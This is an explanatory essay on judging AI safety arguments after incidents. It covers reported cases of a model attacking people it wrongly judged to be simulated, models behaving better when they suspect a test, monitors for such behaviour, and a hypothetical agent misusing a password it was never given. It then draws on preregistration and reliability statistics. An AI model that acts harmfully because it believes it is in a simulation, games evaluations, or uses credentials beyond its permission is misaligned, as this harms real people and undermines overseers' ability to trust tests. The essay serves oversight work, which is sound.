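In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. In experiments using simulated copies of AISI's original test, Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

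AISI's recommendation is the safer rule for failures. In the real incident, the model's belief that everything was simulated was part of what went wrong, so evaluators who set aside every harmful run in which a model expressed that belief would lose the runs most like the incident. Anthropic accepts part of this, since it is concerned that a model would think aggressive actions acceptable in a simulation when it may not be able to tell whether it is in one.

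Good scores can mislead because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Suppose a developer's model helped a customer break into a network. In tests, the old model gives such help in 30% of runs and never suspects a test. The repaired model gives it in only 10%, but it suspects a test in two thirds of its runs and always refuses in those. In the remaining third, it helps 30% of the time, the same rate as the old model.

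A reviewer can make a cautious estimate by dividing the failure rate by the share of runs in which the model did not suspect a test. This works only if evaluators can tell when a model is suspicious, and models do not write down everything that influences their actions. Anthropic tried to look beyond Mythos 5's written reasoning by using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, but it is a reason not to treat a model's silence about testing as proof that it suspects nothing.

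Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of AISI's incident on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Rerunning the same test would not settle this. Researchers could instead run old and new models on several versions of a test, from obviously artificial to as realistic as possible. If the new model's advantage shrinks as the test becomes more realistic, awareness of being evaluated probably accounts for part of that advantage.

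### METR's two reviews of one risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which use evaluations and other evidence to argue how dangerous its models are. Outsiders have reviewed these reports from early on. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a report on misalignment risk as practice for future obligations, along with an internal Anthropic review and one by METR.

In May 2026 METR published its reviews of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field, and concluded that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

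Part of that evidence was an internal survey of 16 people about their use of the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It had also found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Even if all 16 had said the model could not do the work, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed (the 95% upper confidence bound, assuming a random sample). A larger survey would narrow that range but would not correct people's misjudgements of what the model does for them. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative and had overlooked in its argument how much AI might speed up AI research before automating it completely.

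Anthropic was going to revise the section, so METR wrote a second review covering the changes it expected, which removed one significant issue and one minor one. METR published both reviews, recommended that readers refer to the original, and promised to write another if the final changes affected its opinions. Keeping the original review matters because a corrected report can look stronger without containing any new evidence. For example, better wording can fix a misleading summary of a 16-person survey without adding any respondents.

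METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model was incapable of R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low.

The outside evidence is a good reason to worry less about Opus 4.6, but not a reason to trust the next risk report more. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A new model will also have no public record on its first day, and a model that a company uses only internally may never have one. Readers must then rely much more on the report itself, so the weakness METR found would matter far more.

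### Checks on a revised evaluation

A developer can hold back part of its new test. Suppose it commissions twenty scenarios after an incident. The team repairing the model works with ten of them and sees neither the other ten nor their results until the model is finished. If the model then fails in 5% of runs on the first ten and 25% on the rest, the team has mostly taught it to pass the scenarios they worked with. The reserved scenarios need to tempt the model in different ways, since ten versions of the same impossible exercise would reveal little about a model with Opus 4.7's fault. The developer can use the reserved scenarios only once, because their results will influence the next repair.

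The blocking monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably caught the behaviour in them, as one would expect. A classifier it had built for another purpose would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Those uneven results are a better guide to how a monitor will handle unexpected behaviour. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" (October report, quoted in Bot Mutiny). Replaying the October cases would be the easiest way to confirm this, but the least convincing. New cases written by people who have not seen how the monitors work would be a harder test.

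People outside the company should write some of the scenarios, but that is not enough by itself. An outside partner built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and neither company noticed the open internet connection. Outsiders also need enough access to find problems that nobody has pointed out to them. METR's agreement to investigate the incidents covers transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

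Evaluators should run both the old and new tests on both the old and new models. If the old model passes the old test but fails the new one, the new test detects something the old one missed. The new model's score on the old test can also show whether the repair made anything worse. If evaluators run only the new test on only the new model, a pass could mean that the model is safe or that the test is easy. They should also test several older models besides the one that failed. Without that comparison, Anthropic's drop from 82% to about 30% would have looked like much more progress than it was.

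Finally, the developer should keep a public log of changes, like the one at the front of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, Anthropic recorded there that it had red-teamed, or deliberately attacked, one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system. Without the log, few readers would have noticed that the claim had become narrower. The entry omits whether this affected the conclusion about risk. A good log would include that, along with the old wording and the date on which the developer learned of each problem. For changes to a test, it should also include whether the developer had already seen the new model's score.

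## Fixing predictions before the new evidence arrives

A change log records what a developer altered after a failure. Before the next results come in, the developer can also write down what it expects them to be, so that it can't later adjust its predictions to match them unnoticed. Medical researchers and psychologists have recorded predictions in advance for years, and have also learned how people get around the practice.

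### How preregistration works

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) defines preregistration as freezing the decisions about a study on a public third-party repository before seeing the data, and ideally before collecting any. The researchers write down their hypothesis, the measurements, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical analysis. The repository dates and locks the document, so readers can compare the published paper with the plan.

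In a registered report, the researcher first sends the study plan to a journal, whose reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result.

Preregistration guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the data. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing and a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. If the team reports only that one, the drug will seem to work. Researchers can also mislead themselves, because dropping an odd participant or stopping early often seems reasonable once they have seen the numbers.

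It also guards against presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as one held beforehand. If the drug seems to help only women over 60, the team may write its paper as though it had expected this, and readers will credit the team with a prediction it never made.

Developers who write safety arguments have the same opportunities. After an incident, a developer can decide that its safety claim did not cover the victim's system, or that its monitor was never meant to catch that kind of attack.

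### Positive results before and after registration

Large American heart trials produced far fewer successes once researchers began registering them. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded at over $500,000 a year each. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which were registered before publication, only 2 (8%) did.

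Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. The later drugs weren't compared with stronger treatments more often, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo for comparison, against 60% of the earlier ones. Company money doesn't explain the drop either, because it would tend to push results the other way. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the change. Registering a trial before publication is also a weaker safeguard than registering it before collecting data. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so some teams may have registered when their trials were well under way.

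The later group provides the best evidence that registration had an effect. In 12 of those 25 trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If all 25 teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. The earlier teams therefore had ample opportunity to switch outcomes, although this doesn't prove they did.

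Psychology has a similar gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

A figure of 96% is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting each effect, and few psychology studies are large enough for that. But the comparison can't separate the effect of fixing the analysis from that of the journal's promise to publish, which adds failures that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. To isolate the effect of preregistration, someone would have to choose at random which studies had to be preregistered.

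### Testing the excuse that only the details were wrong

In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the 97 studies that had originally found an effect, only 36 found it again when repeated. In 11 cases, the original researchers had raised concerns about the replication protocol (the detailed procedure) that the replicators had not fully addressed before they began, and only one of these replications succeeded. Critics argued that the effects were real and that flawed protocols were a likely reason for the failures.

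A developer makes the same excuse when it says that its system is safe and that the test it failed was badly designed. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) checked this excuse in psychology by taking 10 of the 11 disputed replications and preparing two protocols for each. One was the 2015 protocol, and the other was revised to address the original researchers' objections. The team submitted the revised protocol to a journal as a registered report, and the reviewers, many of whom had run the original studies, could ask for more changes until the journal accepted it.

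Some of the changes were small. In an experiment with young children, one team replaced the comparison pictures of caterpillars with pictures of frogs. Another recruited students at elite universities rather than online workers, who might have been distracted. Several laboratories then collected data for each study, and the studies had 13,955 participants in total. In half of the studies, the laboratories randomly assigned participants to the old or new protocol.

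The table gives the size of the effects as a correlation, r, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the strongest possible.

| Version of the ten studies | Median participants | Median effect (r) | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | 0.37 | 10 of 10 |
| Replications published in 2015 | 86 | 0.11 | 1 of 10 |
| 2015 protocols, repeated with more people | 563 | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
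| Revised protocols | 630 | 0.05 | 2 of 10 |

If the details had been the problem, the revised protocols should have brought the effects back to near 0.37. On average they raised r by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. The highest value in either 95% confidence interval was 0.05, less than a sixth of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37. Ebersole and colleagues also calculated that about nine of the ten revised replications should have been significant if they were consistent with the original findings.

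The excuse did slightly better in individual cases. For a study of how people reconcile after a conflict, the revised protocol raised the effect from 0.02 to 0.09, though the original study had found 0.27. But for a study of racial attitudes, the revision moved the effect in the wrong direction, from 0.05 to −0.16. With ten comparisons, either change could be due to chance.

Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expert advice is useless. The 2015 teams had already worked hard on their protocols, and if an original finding was false, no protocol could have reproduced it. That possibility limits what the project can show about expert review, but it doesn't help the critics, who had said the findings were true. The team also chose the ten studies because of the objections, so they aren't typical. Still, effects often shrink even when researchers take care in advance. *Investigating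 the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers new tests of claims from 164 papers, with protocols that experts had reviewed beforehand. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

Someone judging a revised safety argument can copy much of this design. The people who blamed the earlier failure on a detail should agree to the corrected test before it begins, so that they can't find a new fault in it afterwards. Testers should run the old version beside the new one, as in the comparison of Epic's two sepsis models. They also shouldn't treat the experts' approval as a test result. Reviewers had approved all ten revised protocols, but eight still produced no significant effect.

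### When researchers depart from the plan

Few researchers follow their plans exactly. Claesen and colleagues examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the articles' 38 plans. In 4 cases they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and the other 7 plans left out something essential, such as the analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed the plan throughout, 1 disclosed every change, and 24 had at least one change that the article didn't fully disclose.

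Some of these changes were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and disclosed the error. Other changes could have affected the conclusions. In 18 of the 27 studies the researchers changed the statistical analysis, and in 13 of those they didn't disclose all the changes.

A public plan can be useful even when researchers don't follow it. The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) criticises a psychology paper whose abstract calls the study preregistered, although the published analysis doesn't match the plan. Readers could find the mismatch because the plan was on a public website.

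Departing from the plan isn't always bad. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, judges each departure by its effect on the severity of the test, meaning how likely the test was to show that the claim was false if it was. Researchers may have good reason to deviate when something unforeseen happens, when the plan contains a mistake or a gap, or when one of its assumptions turns out to be wrong. Mayo, whose idea of severity Lakens uses, supports this case for preregistration in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026).

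Suppose a developer plans to count its monitor's misses from a log, but finds that the log lacks a tenth of the sessions. Recovering those sessions makes the test more severe, because they might contain more misses. Leaving out a missed attack because the attacker behaved strangely makes the test less severe, because the developer would probably have kept an equally strange attack that the monitor caught.

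Rubin (2025) objects that allowing such changes raises the risk of a false positive by an unknown amount. This is a real difficulty, because nobody can list the changes a researcher would have made if the data had come out differently. Reporting the result with and without the change removes much of this difficulty. In one study that Claesen and colleagues examined, the researchers had excluded four people for a reason that wasn't in their plan. They disclosed this and reported that including those people made no difference to the results.

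### A retracted paper about replication

In November 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported in *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments. The repeat attempts gave significant results 86% of the time. When one laboratory tested another's discovery, the effect was on average 97% as large as before. They concluded that this "justifies confidence in rigor enhancing methods", including preregistration. The Center for Open Science, which promotes these methods and whose director was one of the researchers, announced the result under the title *The reforms are working*.

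Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's records. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they argue that the project set out to study whether effects shrink as scientists keep investigating them, rather than replicability, and that its researchers had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although they claimed they had. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, citing among its reasons the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

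In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the dispute for the journal. The paper also claimed that the laboratories had preregistered their pilot studies, but Hullman could find plans for only a handful. In a comment on the post, one of the critics says that the editors were open to a new paper on the original question. No later version seems to have appeared.

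The retraction removes the support for the claim that careful methods had made the 16 effects so reproducible. It doesn't mean that the effects are false or that the laboratories failed to reproduce them. A developer could repeat the paper's mistake by preregistering a test of how many attacks its monitor catches, then announcing a fall in false alarms as a confirmed prediction. A reviewer should therefore check that the plan contains the specific claim the developer wants credit for.

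### A prediction form for a revised safety argument

A developer can record its predictions on a short form before the revised version goes into use. Suppose a company lets AI agents write software on its own network, and a monitor reads each agent's session to flag any use of a password that nobody gave the agent. In November the monitor missed an agent that had found an administrator's password in an old file, written that it had permission to use it, and opened a customer database. The monitoring team finds that version 1 of the monitor read only the first part of long sessions and the misuse came later, so version 2 reads whole sessions.

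That diagnosis may be right, but the monitor could also tend to accept agents' claims that they have permission. The company therefore hires a testing firm to stage 200 misuses, half early in a session and half late. In half of each group, the agent claims to have permission.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Monitor 2.0. Form completed on 4 January 2027. |
| Claim | The monitor flags at least 90% of password misuses within ten minutes. |
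| Scope | Agents writing software on the company's own network. The claim does not cover agents that are trying to evade the monitor. |
| Predicted events | Version 2.0 flags at least 188 of the 200 staged misuses in time, and raises false alarms in no more than 1% of ordinary sessions. On the same staged sessions, version 1 flags at least 90 of the 100 early misuses and no more than 5 of the late ones. |
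| Forbidden events | Version 2.0 misses a misuse, staged or real, because it did not read that part of the session. It misses more than 8 of the 100 staged misuses in which the agent claims permission. |
| Observation period | 11 January to 11 April 2027. If the firm stages fewer than 200 misuses, the result is "incomplete" and not a pass. |
| Who counts | The testing firm keeps the list of staged sessions secret until the end. Auditors from outside the monitoring team read 1,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random. |
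| Grounds for withdrawal | Fewer than 188 staged misuses flagged in time, any forbidden event, or any missed misuse that reaches customer data. The company withdraws the claim within one working day and tells everyone who relies on it. |

The threshold is 188 rather than 180, which is 90% of 200, because a mediocre monitor might pass by luck. A monitor that catches 90% of misuses would have about a 3% chance of reaching 188, while one that catches 97% would have about a 99% chance. With a threshold of 180, the 90% monitor would pass more often than not.

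Running version 1 on the same sessions tests the diagnosis. If it also misses many of the early misuses, failing to read to the end can't have been its only problem. There is a limit for agents that claim permission because a good overall score could hide a weakness in the situation that led to the incident.

The scope excludes agents that try to evade the monitor. This exception is large, and a reader may decide that it makes the claim too narrow to be useful. But the reader can see it in January, and it would look like an excuse if it were first added after an incident in March.

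The auditors are there because missed misuse produces no alert, and a monitoring team that trusts its own repair could overlook it, as the hospital staff at Yakima overlooked their problem. Even 1,000 sessions may be too few to find a rare misuse, so the company should also count any cases that customers or its own security staff report.

One real miss wouldn't disprove a claim of 90%, but the company has chosen to withdraw the claim if a miss reaches customer data, because it doesn't want to wait for a second miss before looking into the cause. Conditions like this are easier to agree on in advance, when nobody knows whose work they will count against.

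### Changing the form without losing the record

A company can fix its predictions in advance and still change its system whenever it likes, if it dates each change and starts a new count. Safety teams may object that they can't work with fixed plans because attackers find new methods, companies replace their models every few months, and a team that discovers a dangerous gap shouldn't leave it open for months to protect an experiment. These are good reasons not to freeze the system, but the predictions can still be fixed for each version.

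Psychologists already have a procedure for revising a research plan. According to *Update your preregistration*, a guide to the PsychArchives repository, researchers who haven't yet had access to their data can submit a new plan with a short description of what has changed. The new plan normally gets its own timestamp and identifier, and the old one stays on record. The guide recommends a separate report of deviations for later changes. Willroth and Atherton (2024) argue in *Best Laid Plans* that a plan remains valuable after researchers depart from it, as long as they document the changes well.

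The monitoring example shows why each version needs its own count. Suppose the company replaces the AI model inside the monitor on 15 February and calls the result version 2.1. By then, version 2.0 has flagged 78 of 80 staged misuses. Version 2.1 flags 110 of the remaining 120. Together they have flagged 188 of 200, exactly the number on the form. But the version now in use has flagged only 91.7%, down from 97.5% for version 2.0 and below the 94% the form requires. The company should report the two results separately and have the testing firm stage another 80 misuses for version 2.1.

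Separate counts have two drawbacks. If every small change restarts the count, no version will build up much of a record, as happened with the IHME's early Covid-19 models. Teams might also put off useful repairs to protect a good score. The form can reduce both problems by listing in advance the changes that don't restart the count, such as a new layout for the alerts page. Any change that could affect which sessions the monitor flags should restart it. The testing firm can also give each new version a short record on its first day by running it on a fresh set of reserved sessions.

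The company can make an urgent repair at once and file the amended form later the same day. The failure that prompted the repair stays in the old version's record, and the new version's count starts from the time of the amendment. If the company also wants to relax a threshold, it should give its reason and record whether anyone involved had already seen results. Suppose it raises the limit on false alarms from 1% to 2% in March, after the monitor has reached 1.6%. The higher limit may be sensible, because staff may be coping well with the extra alerts, but version 2.0 has still failed the prediction the company made in January.

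## Letting trust grow with the record

Once a company has dated a new version of its safety argument and committed to its predictions, each clean result should raise trust in that version a little. A clean record can show fairly quickly that a repair removed a known fault, but it takes far longer to show that the whole system is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company's AI agent deleted customers' backups, the company repaired the fault, and the agent has since completed 3,000 runs without any failure. Its true failure rate might be zero, but an agent that fails once in 5,000 runs would produce the same record more than half the time. Statisticians therefore ask how high the failure rate could be before such a record would be surprising.

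If the agent fails in a proportion p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

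If an agent's failure rate were above the bound, it would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests this long. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe beforehand. The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only three in five, the bound rises to 5/n, or 1 in 600 after 3,000 runs.

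### Whether the repair worked

The company can learn more about the particular fault it repaired, because it knows something about how that fault behaves. Suppose the repair started with a 0.8 chance of having removed the fault, the base rate for ordinary software fixes, and that the fault will otherwise recur once in 1,000 runs. The chance that the repair failed, after n clean runs, is:

0.2(0.999)ⁿ / [0.8 + 0.2(0.999)ⁿ]

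The numerator is the chance that the repair failed and the fault stayed hidden for n runs. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the repair worked.

| Clean runs | Chance the repair failed, if the fault recurs once in 1,000 runs | Chance the repair failed, if the fault recurs once in 10,000 runs | 95% upper bound on failures from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | None |
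| 1,000 | 8.4% | 18.4% | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1.2% | 15.6% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 8.4% | 1 in 3,333 |

After 3,000 clean runs, the company can be nearly certain that the old fault is gone. But the formula covers only whether the old fault remains. It leaves out any fault that the repair introduced and any that nobody has found yet. The company has only the rule of three for those faults, and by that rule the repaired agent could still be failing about once in 1,000 runs, as often as before.

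The result also depends heavily on the recurrence rate, which the company may barely know. If the fault appeared once in the first 1,000 runs, its true rate could reasonably be anywhere between about 1 in 180 and 1 in 40,000. A reviewer should therefore repeat the calculation using a rate much lower than the company's.

Testers can learn faster if they know how to provoke the fault, as Fritz Hager did at Tyler. Suppose the old version fails in half of its runs under certain conditions, and there is a 20% chance that the repair didn't work. Ten clean runs of the new version under the same conditions reduce that chance to about 0.02%. But those runs are much weaker evidence about other faults, since an agent that failed in a quarter of its runs would still have a 6% chance of passing all ten.

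### How much testing to ask for after another failure

If the agent fails during the count, the company must repair it again and decide how many clean runs to require next time. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). That required about 4,600 demands on a simulator without a failure.

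One proposal was to repeat the same test after each failure and repair. This ignored the failure, though it seemed cautious because it also gave the software no credit for its earlier successes. Software with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the test. If it took the test 70 times, it would be more likely than not to pass at least once.

Littlewood and Wright counted all the test results, assumed that the repair had changed nothing, and treated every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. If the software failed on the first demand, it then needed 6,634 demands without another failure. It needed 5,635 if it failed on the 1,000th demand and only 2,033 if it failed on the 4,602nd, because the failure-free demands before the failure still counted.

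They preferred a stricter rule, based on how likely the software is to run without failing for a given amount of future use. Under their assumptions, after n demands without a failure, the chance that the next m will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Software that has just handled 4,602 demands without failing has a 99% chance of handling the next 46, but only an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000.

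| Failures so far | Total demands needed for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands needed for a 99% chance that the next 46 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |

Under the stricter rule, even a failure on the 4,602nd demand means that another 4,627 clean demands are needed. A company can apply this rule and still keep a separate count for each version by requiring more clean demands from the next version.

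Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair changed nothing, which a team that has removed a real fault may think unfair. They argue that some faults cause thousands of times more failures than others, so removing one may hardly improve the software. They also admit that their assumption can be too generous, since a bad repair can make the software much worse.

### Discounting past failures

Engineers who test military equipment and other hardware often give credit for repairs. They estimate a fix effectiveness factor, the share of a fault's failure rate that the repair removes. If a fault caused one failure in 1,000 runs and the factor is 0.8, they expect it to cause one failure in 5,000 runs after the repair. AECL's claim that the Therac-25 had become 100,000 times safer amounted to a factor of 0.99999 for the whole machine.

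A factor of 0.8 means that the repair removed 80% of the problem. This is different from a 0.8 chance that the repair worked completely, although both give an expected failure rate of 1 in 5,000 runs on the first day. After 3,000 clean runs, someone who was sure of the 80% reduction should still expect 1 in 5,000. Someone who thought the repair had either worked completely or not at all should now expect about 1 failure from the old fault in 80,000 runs, because the clean runs have nearly ruled out a failed repair.

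These factors usually come from the judgement of engineers, who may have designed the repair themselves. A rule credited to the reliability engineer David Lloyd bases the discount on test results instead. It counts an old failure as a fraction of a failure, and that fraction is the upper bound on the fault's rate given the clean tests since the repair. With a 95% bound, the fraction is about 3/n after n clean tests, so after 30 the old failure counts as a tenth of a failure. This is reasonable for a fault that used to appear every few tests. But if a fault appears once in 1,000 runs, 30 tests have a 97% chance of missing it, so the team would probably get most of the discount even if the repair did nothing.

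Some teams delete a failure from the count once they have repaired its cause. Suppose an agent fails once every 500 runs, each time because of a different fault, and the company repairs each fault perfectly. If the company deletes all the failures, its record after 3,000 runs will show none, and the rule of three will put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The agent has actually failed six times, which is twice that rate, and nothing suggests that it will stop. Deleting the failures also discards evidence about how many faults the company's process lets through.

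Software can improve a great deal as people repair it, which is a fair objection to counting every failure in full. Reliability-growth models estimate this improvement from the failure record. If the gaps between failures grow from 500 runs to 1,000 and then 2,000, the repairs are probably helping, but if the gaps stay at 500, the repairs aren't helping much, however good each one looks. To use one of these models, the company needs the date and cause of every failure, including those it has repaired. It can then report the full failure count beside the one discounted for repairs.

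### Reasoning from the worst case

Each of these estimates depends on a prior, the probabilities assigned to possible failure rates before testing. Littlewood and Wright's prior made every rate equally likely, which is convenient but hard to defend for a real system. With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors need to make only a few statements they can defend. They then use the prior that leads to the worst conclusion among all those consistent with their statements.

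*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who will say only that they are 90% sure the agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this puts 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on whichever rate gives the worst result. Before any testing, that rate is 100%, so the expected failure rate is about 10%.

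An agent that always fails could not have completed 1,000 clean runs. After such a record, the most damaging possibility is an agent that fails about once in 900 runs, because a much worse agent would probably have failed by then and a much better one would do less harm. The worst-case expected failure rate drops to about 1 in 7,200. The assessor's 90% figure still has to be right, because the method makes worst-case assumptions only about what the assessor did not specify.

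In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method to records that contain failures. An assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and assigns a probability to each. Their formula then gives the lowest probability that the next m demands will be failure-free, across all priors that match the assessor's probabilities.

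They compared their results with those of Littlewood and Wright. From the earlier prior, they kept only the probabilities of three ranges for the chance of failure per demand: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. To have a 99% chance that the next 46 demands would be free of failures, the software now needed 46,861 demands without a failure, up from 4,602. With one failure, it needed 52,320, up from 9,229. The original figures were therefore low largely because of the prior's smooth shape, which Littlewood and Wright had chosen because they lacked better information.

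Sometimes no amount of clean running is enough after a failure. Suppose the assessor had divided the ranges at one in a million and 1 in 1,000. After a single failure, even an endless clean record could not guarantee more than a 95.5% chance that the next 46 demands would be clean. The failure rules out perfect software, and the assessor's stated beliefs still allow a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. The assessor needs evidence other than test results, perhaps from analysing the code, to justify a separate probability for rates below 1 in 10,000.

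### Whether the old version's record still counts

A company whose agent completed 100,000 clean runs before it failed will still want to use that record as evidence. The 2020 study by Littlewood and colleagues examined what an old system's record can contribute to confidence in a supposedly better replacement. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

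| Clean demands on the new system | Expected failure rate in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

A short clean record greatly improves the estimate, but no record can bring it below 0.1%. The assessor has said only that the new system is no worse than the old one, and that the old one is no worse than 0.1%, so both might be exactly that bad. Littlewood and colleagues show that the limit disappears if the old system might have been free of faults and the assessor is confident enough in the replacement. A company whose old version has already failed can't assume it was free of faults, so it would have to give a more detailed account of how reliable that version probably was.

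They also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's prior for it and update that prior with failure-free results. In one of their examples, the expected failure rate after 100,000 failure-free demands could be as high as 1 in 38,000, but the shortcut would give about 1 in 112,000. The assessor has overlooked the possibility that the change turned a bad system into a mediocre one, which can pass many tests before it fails.

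Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious figure for an assessor's confidence that a bug fix made things no worse, reasoning that programmers improve software more often than they damage it. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) notes that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information from the old system.

The old record is most useful when a change can only prevent failures, such as adding an independent monitor that can stop the system. The hardware circuit that AECL finally fitted to the Therac-25 was such a change. Unless the designers made a mistake, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this unconditional improvement, because it holds no matter how good the old system was.

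Without that condition, more clean runs of the old system can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor can guarantee in the new one, because in the worst case the change made things worse if the old system was excellent. With the condition, each clean run of the old system helps. If the assessor is 95% sure that the change was an improvement, a long enough old record can bring their guaranteed confidence in the new system close to 95% on its first day. Raising it further requires clean runs of the new system.

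Old results can count for much less than new ones even when the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car moving from winter to summer traffic in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In that example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted for about as much as 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes to future work, and its car had not failed in either season. A repaired system's old record would probably count for even less.

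### Updating trust while the system runs

If a system has had thousands of successes, two new failures hardly change its success rate, even though they may be the first sign that something has gone wrong. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a method that reacts faster to such failures. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty.

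The method was tested on a simulated self-driving car that has to recognise traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests, its detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956 before any allowance for doubts about the test data. During the drive, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The results are added to the overall count, and if there were violations, a penalty then turns some of the belief into disbelief.

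Ten clean frames would raise belief in the claim by only about 0.0002. If two of the ten frames were violations instead, adding them to the count would by itself lower belief by less than 0.001. But those ten frames have a disbelief of 2/12, and if the penalty reduces belief in the claim by the same fraction, belief falls to about 0.80. It would recover only after many more clean frames.

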